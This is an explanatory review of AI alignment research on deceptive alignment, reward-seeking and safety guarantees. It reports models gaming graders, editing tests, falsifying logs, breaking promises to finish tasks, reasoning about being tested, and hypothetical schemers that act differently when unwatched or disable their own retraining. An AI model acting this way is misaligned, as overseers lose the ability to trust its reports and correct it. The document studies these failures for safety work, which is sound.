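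When slack is low, training is unlikely to produce a model that knowingly gives up reward. Suppose developers train a model to help scientists, and it develops a general curiosity. Curiosity would sometimes distract it from helping, so training with little slack would tend to remove the curiosity, though it might survive with more slack.

But strict training can't correct a wrong goal that never lowers the model's reward. If the only gold things in training are coins, a model whose goal is to get gold things in general does as well as one whose goal is to get gold coins. To distinguish the two, developers need more varied data, such as a situation where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin. Carlsmith calls this mundane adversarial training, because it uses only situations that developers can create.

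Xu's three kinds of model are roughly what would remain with very little slack and very varied data. Low slack removes models that sacrifice reward for other aims, and varied data makes models with wrong goals earn less reward. Neither removes a model that pursues reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, because such a model adapts its behaviour to whatever the developers reward.

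Carlsmith has the impression that pretraining has less slack than fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. He calls this view naive and doesn't argue for it in detail, but developers' training practices offer some support. Pretraining penalizes the model at every token, over trillions of tokens. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used far less compute, and it also penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, so the optimal policy earned less than the maximum reward. Later models have had far more reinforcement learning, so the difference may be shrinking. Carlsmith thinks developers could probably reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

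Carlsmith leans towards wanting less slack, because it would give developers more confidence about which kind of model they will get. Some people hope that a model will learn to be honest even though human raters will sometimes reward dishonest answers. Slack makes that possible, but he asks why a model that departs from maximal reward should depart in the direction its developers want. It might waste time or pursue some odd interest instead. One possible answer is that a rule like "just be honest" may be simpler than the alternatives, but he is wary of wishful thinking here too.

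This warning also applies to stopping early in the hope that a model will learn honest answers before its supervisors' mistakes.

### Does counting models show anything?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against the counting argument by using the same reasoning to reach the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. The reasoning is that a network that generalises has to give particular answers on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers, so there are more networks that overfit.

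Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw 992 problems in training, so a function can fit all of those perfectly and give any answers to the other 99,999,008. Almost all such functions do terribly on new problems, but the trained network generalised.

Belrose and Pope also consider whether networks might be unable to represent the bad functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing would give 50%. These bad solutions lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right.

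Belrose and Pope argue that the mistake is to assume that all possibilities are equally likely when there is no obvious reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain a separate goal that one could swap for another, which is the assumption that makes counting goals seem natural.

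Hubinger replied that he counts algorithms, or the programs that implement them, and had never meant to count functions. He agreed that counting functions gives absurd results. In the simplest version of his count, every bit of a long program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A short algorithm fixes only a few of these bits, so many different programs implement it.

This reverses the result for addition. Suppose a program has 20,000 bits, and a general method for adding takes 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 are free, so 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A table of the 992 training answers needs about 14,200 bits for the answers alone, since each is one of 19,999 numbers, and that leaves at most 5,800 bits free. Programs that add correctly therefore outnumber those that store the table by a factor of at least 2^13,200.

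So the overfitting example refutes counting over functions but not counting over programs. It remains unclear whether programs are a good guide to neural networks. Belrose objected that counting programs builds in a strong preference for short ones, and that nothing shows gradient descent shares it. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but that nobody understands them well enough to do this. He acknowledged that his argument that deception is likely was not airtight, and that many of its assumptions could be wrong.

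Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have said the same of overfitting, which turned out not to happen. They also doubt that training would produce a schemer because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

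Zero loss does not settle the matter, whichever side is right. Goldstein's networks and the ordinary network all fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only the ordinary network generalised.

### Does more reinforcement learning make models pursue the score?

Experiments can test part of this dispute by checking whether models focus more on their reward as training continues. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored that goes beyond the scenario the task presents. For instance, a model told to fill in a survey might reason about whether a hidden check will compare its answers.

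Metagaming increased during this training on both alignment and capability tests. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it.

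But more thinking about reward did not always change the model's actions. In a survey about seeking power, the model considered more and more ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested behaviour more directly. If a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues their intentions. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

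1. They wrote fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how far their style followed the grader's supposed preference.

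They needed a conflict between two authorities because a model given information only about the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so a model could not copy the behaviour.

They applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, with 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

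A further test set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, the preferences were reversed. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
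|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made its honesty depend more on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to develop stronger reward-seeking.

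Other experiments measured reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is checked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models built on the same DeepSeek base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, exploited such flaws in 0.4–0.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 12–16%. The models' whole post-training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

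*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment where reward hacking was possible. It also measured their reward hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate there rose from 4% before this training to 41% after both stages. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had therefore learned something more general than a trick for one environment. But a habit of exploiting tests can spread to new problems without the model having reward as its goal, so this is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the experiment with changed beliefs.

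None of these studies measured how close training came to maximal reward. In the o3 results, the model's sensitivity to the grader grew between checkpoints of an unfinished run, without needing a perfect fit. This counts against the view that models will start to take the grader into account only if training requires near-perfect scores. The results don't show that reward-seeking earned o3 a higher reward, or that more training would make reward-seeking dominant.

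The evidence for deceptive alignment itself is weaker. A model may follow the grader because it values approval or because approval helps it reach a later goal, and only the second would be deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both cases. Their evidence of an increase during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and depends on the fictional documents having changed only the beliefs they were meant to change.

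Later safety training had uneven effects. OpenAI found that between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log-falsification task, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a coding task that was impossible to complete, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where high scores would prevent the model's release. A comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI as observing that reasoning about reward also increased when models that had already had safety training received more capabilities training, though OpenAI had not studied this effect in depth.

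## Can a safety guarantee survive incomplete training?

Arguments for deceptive alignment give reasons why a model might be dangerous even if it performs perfectly in training. A developer who wants to use a model needs to argue from good performance in training to safety in use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument without assuming perfect training. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

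"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the company resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. People can't check all of its work, so the company trains it through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right. A human judge, or a model of one, decides between them, and the debaters' rewards depend on that decision.

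Debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes what a library call does, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code.

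Buhl and colleagues divide their argument into four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain more than a small amount by switching to any other strategy.
2. In any such approximate equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
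4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

None of these claims requires zero loss or maximal reward, but the first still requires training to get close to the best possible play.

### How developers could tell that training has gone far enough

To support the first claim, developers would have to show that good players exist, that training has converged, and that it converged close to the best equilibrium.

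Buhl and colleagues would use a mathematical proof to show that good debaters exist. The proof would have to cover debaters with realistic amounts of computing power, since older results about debate assumed unlimited computing power. As evidence that training has converged, they suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.

A training run can converge on a strategy that is far from the best one. Suppose a debater that reviews code wins 30% of its debates by checking for common mistakes. Running tests on the code would win 60%, but every small change to the debater's current strategy makes it worse, so training doesn't change it. We can't detect this problem by looking for diminishing returns. Even a well-measured plateau doesn't show what a better training method could reach. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, higher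 numerical precision alone raised the plateau.

The claim that training ends near the best equilibrium has the least evidence. For simple games whose strategies fit in a table, known algorithms find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence, because a debate between neural networks is not such a game. They have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor solution. A model might also avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. They suspect this is the main danger, but they give no evidence for this and don't yet know how to rule the danger out.

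### Replacing zero loss with an error rate

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective. The network may be too small to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample, and developers stop before the optimiser has found the best fit. They conclude that developers need to limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. But falling short of the optimum does not by itself make a model unsafe. Buhl and colleagues accept that an agent will make mistakes and ask how many it would need to make to do serious harm.

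Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, for an average of 10 bad actions per run. If one bad action is enough to ruin the research, this error rate is far too high. But if successful sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions, and the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in any one run is about one in 4 million.

Errors that cluster are much more dangerous. The average would also be 10 bad actions per run if a third of the runs contained 30 and the rest contained none, and sabotage would then succeed a third of the time. Without some assumption about how errors cluster, we can guarantee only that the chance of sabotage is at most 10/30. To guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand, sabotage would have to require 10,000 bad actions, which is every action in the run.

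Because a scheming model might misbehave in exactly the cases where the judge can't catch it, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They rely on the setting to limit the damage. The company keeps retraining the agent while the agent works. It also runs several debates about the finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over many runs, since 100 runs would contain about 1,000 bad actions.

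### A debate that tolerates imperfect play

Good play leads to correct answers only if the rules make dishonesty a losing strategy. In older versions of debate, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody can work out its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which one to challenge.

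*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with this. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low, and the debate then settles whether the claim is true. The prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

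The estimator can also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument, if small doubts about its parts add up to a large doubt about the whole. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. Let *s* be the largest factor by which errors can grow in one step: if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *s* × *e*. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this factor as ρ.)

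- **A proof with 100 necessary steps** has *s* = 100. If exactly one random step is wrong each time, each step is wrong only 1% of the time, but the proof always fails.
- **A majority of studies** can have a much smaller *s*. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each is wrong with probability 1%, this happens at most 4% of the time, however the errors cluster, so *s* = 4.

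The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, then joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had built their sketch around this protocol before the paper's first version came out. They also do not supply evidence that real research questions are stable.

### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

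In the corrected theorem, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. If the prover breaks questions down through *d* levels and neither player can gain more than *ε*/*s*^(*d* + 1) by changing strategy, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly. The theorem also requires that, on almost all questions, the prover can answer every smaller claim and the argument is stable.

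With *ε* = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers. The largest reward in the final round is 1, so the gains it allows are very small:

| Error growth per step (*s*) | Levels (*d*) | Largest gain allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.000000002 |

The limit is this strict because honesty earns so little:

1. Rewards grow by a factor of *s* at each level, so that an honest prover can make up its earlier losses when the estimator's mistake finally comes to light. This leaves a reward of only 1/*s*^(*d* + 1) for answering the original question correctly.
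2. An honest prover can earn at least that much on almost every question. Against a good estimator, a prover that is right on a share *c* of questions earns at most about *c* times as much.
3. With *s* = 4 and *d* = 3, the reward for a correct answer is about 0.004. A prover that gets 5% of the questions wrong therefore gives up only 0.0002 per question.

A training run that stops when the possible gains fall below 0.001 could therefore end with a prover that is often wrong. The guarantee survives incomplete training, but only if training responds to very small differences in reward. This condition is much easier to meet when arguments have few levels and a low *s*.

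The estimator may also need far more computing power than the prover. The proof's upper limit on its size includes (*s*^(*d* + 1)/*ε*)², which is about 655 million for *s* = 4, *d* = 3 and *ε* = 0.01. The estimator might need much less in practice, but the proof constructs it using the correct answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The result therefore helps to show that good players exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training can find them.

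Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. If the prover can't produce a stable argument, a good estimator can keep the prover's reward below a known threshold. The protocol then rejects the argument, so instability makes debate less useful but not less safe. But a high reward is good evidence of success only if the estimator is strong, because a prover could also earn one against a badly trained estimator. Buhl and colleagues propose a test that would help check this, which trains the estimator further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward falls.

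### What continued training can guarantee

Good debate performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later, when the questions may be different. The third claim in the safety case therefore depends on retraining during deployment. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano described when retraining would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about an AI's average behaviour over a long time, because no small number of decisions can do much harm. The main remaining problem is then to find a good training objective, which is roughly what he means by outer alignment.

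He uses three quantities. The most that one decision can cost is *ρ*, the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can train on the results is *k*, and the total number of decisions is *T*. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to be at most proportional to

*ρk*√*T*.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and retraining takes 100 decisions. If we ignore the constant factor, the limit on the total loss is $100,000 after a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. The AI may behave badly whenever the situation changes, but it adapts, and the average cost per decision shrinks.

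The argument has two parts. Christiano first measures the damage from each decision by supposing that the AI will act as an aligned model would from then on. The damage from all the decisions adds up exactly to the total loss. He then uses a standard result for gradient descent on a stream of examples, which limits the total excess loss to

*D*²/(2*η*) + *ηG*²*T*/2.

Here *D* is the greatest distance the weights may have to move, *G* is the size of the largest gradient and *η* is the step size. Small steps take a long time to reach the target, while large steps move the weights too far in response to each example. The best compromise, *η* = *D*/(*G*√*T*), gives a limit of *DG*√*T*.

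This result requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold if the model is compared with the best one that gradient descent can learn. An aligned model would then have to be about as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He also starts by assuming that developers can measure the consequences of each decision perfectly, and admits that they can't.

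Buhl and colleagues allow for an imperfect objective by adding a second term, *ρε*′*T*, for the errors that remain even in equilibrium. With the same costs and an error rate of 0.1%, the limits are:

| Decisions | Loss while adapting | Loss from remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | 10.1 cents |
| 100 million | $1 million | $100,000 | 1.1 cents |
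| 10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 0.2 cents |
| 1 trillion | $100 million | $1 billion | 0.11 cents |

More training reduces the average cost of adapting, but the cost of the remaining errors stays at 0.1 cents per decision.

The limit is useless if one decision can be catastrophic. If *ρ* is everything we have to lose, *ρk*√*T* is even larger, so the guarantee permits total loss. A good average over a million decisions doesn't help if the one failure is an AI shutting down the system that would have retrained it. Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes this case, because it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize resources. He also warns that a low-stakes world can still go wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

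Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case fails in high-stakes settings. They hope to reduce the risk by having the model generate many possible actions and applying debate to them before it acts, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

### When a small training error hides a large loss

Even a very accurate reward model can lead to bad behaviour if training or selection pushes hard enough for a high score. Huang, Block and colleagues studied this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), using best-of-N selection, in which a program samples *N* answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured regret, or how much less true reward the chosen answers earn than those of a better policy.

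A small example shows the problem. Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 49.99% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fabricated but impressive | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001, and it ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. But the results of best-of-N depend on how many answers the program samples:

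| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a fabricated answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Sampling a few answers helps because one of them is usually good, while sampling many is likely to turn up a rare answer that the reward model overrates. An error of size *δ* on one answer in *N* adds only *δ*²/*N* to the mean squared error. So a reward model with mean squared error *m* can be wrong by as much as √(*Nm*) on such an answer, and Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N can grow at about this rate.

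More data does not always solve the problem either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had already shown, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, that a reward model's estimates can converge to the truth, as measured on the kinds of comparison in its data, while a policy based on them does badly. For any number of comparisons above one, there are problems where choosing the highest-scoring answer gives an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible. Lowering the estimates for rarely seen answers fixes this if the data cover good answers well enough.

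### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Huang and colleagues express the necessary condition with a number, *C*, that measures how far a policy has moved from the starting model. *C* is the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The reward model's average error on those answers is at most √(*Cm*).

A policy that always gives good answers doubles their probability, so *C* = 2 and its average error is at most √(2 × 0.0001), or about 0.014. A policy that always fabricates has *C* = 10,000, so its error could be as large as 1, and here it is 1.

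The guarantee returns if the reward model is accurate on the starting model's answers, the starting model gives good answers often enough, and training doesn't move too far from it. Huang and colleagues enforce the last condition with a penalty called the *χ*² divergence. If *r*(*y*) is the predicted reward, the best policy under this penalty gives answer *y* the probability

π(*y*) = πref(*y*) × max(0, (*r*(*y*) − *λ*)/*β*),

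where πref is the starting model, *β* sets the strength of the penalty and *λ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* = 0.02, an answer can become at most about 50 times as likely as before. In the example, fabricated answers rise only from 0.01% to 0.12%.

The KL penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT allows a much larger change, because an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. With *β* = 0.02, 81% of answers would be fabricated. The two penalties aren't equally strong at the same *β*, and a KL penalty with *β* = 0.1 would keep fabrication at 0.14%. But a developer who doesn't know about the error could easily choose a *β* that is too small.

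With the right *β*, Huang and colleagues' method keeps the regret within a constant multiple of √(*Cm*), where *C* is now the value for the better policy used for comparison. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The right *β* depends on *C* and *m*, which developers may not know.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that people usually compare answers instead of giving them numerical rewards. They prove that best-of-N is already optimal if success means winning such comparisons and developers choose *N* well. But it still returns bad answers when *N* is too large, so they propose a different penalty that prevents this. The two papers differ on how good best-of-N can be, but agree that selecting too hard is dangerous.

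Developers might be able to check the guarantee during training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suppose that the predicted and true rewards have a correlation of *q* on the starting policy's behaviour. If training raises the predicted reward by *g* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(*g* − √((1 − *q*²)(*C* − 1)))/*q*

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and a gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 if *C* = 2. If *C* = 11, the formula gives −0.42, so the true reward might have fallen.

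Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models with a small reward model, and used a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose instead to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a *χ*² penalty, but the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

For agents that take many steps, staying close to the starting policy at each step may not be enough. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly smaller doses eventually led to very different blood sugar levels. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better than penalising changes in its individual actions.

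Stopping early can provide a guarantee too. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on imperfect rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They treat each reward as an arrow that points towards the behaviour it favours. If the true reward's arrow is within 30° of the imperfect reward's arrow, a training step within 60° of the imperfect reward's arrow can't lower the true reward. Training should therefore stop when the imperfect reward rises at less than half its fastest possible rate for the same amount of change in behaviour.

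This rule prevented the fall in every experiment but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It works only if developers have a reliable limit on the angle between the two rewards. If they do, stopping before convergence makes the guarantee possible.

The debate safety case has a similar weak point if a model that simulates human judges decides the debates. Even if that model is rarely wrong about typical statements, debaters trained to win could learn to produce the statements it gets wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the model to be reliable on the questions that come up in debates.

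Collecting new human judgements during training can help. In the best-of-N example, only one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers is fabricated, so people checking its ordinary output would probably miss the problem. But if they checked 100 answers returned by best-of-10,000, about 63 would be fabricated, and the developers could retrain the reward model on them. This works only if people can recognise the fabricated answers and if none already in use has done serious harm.
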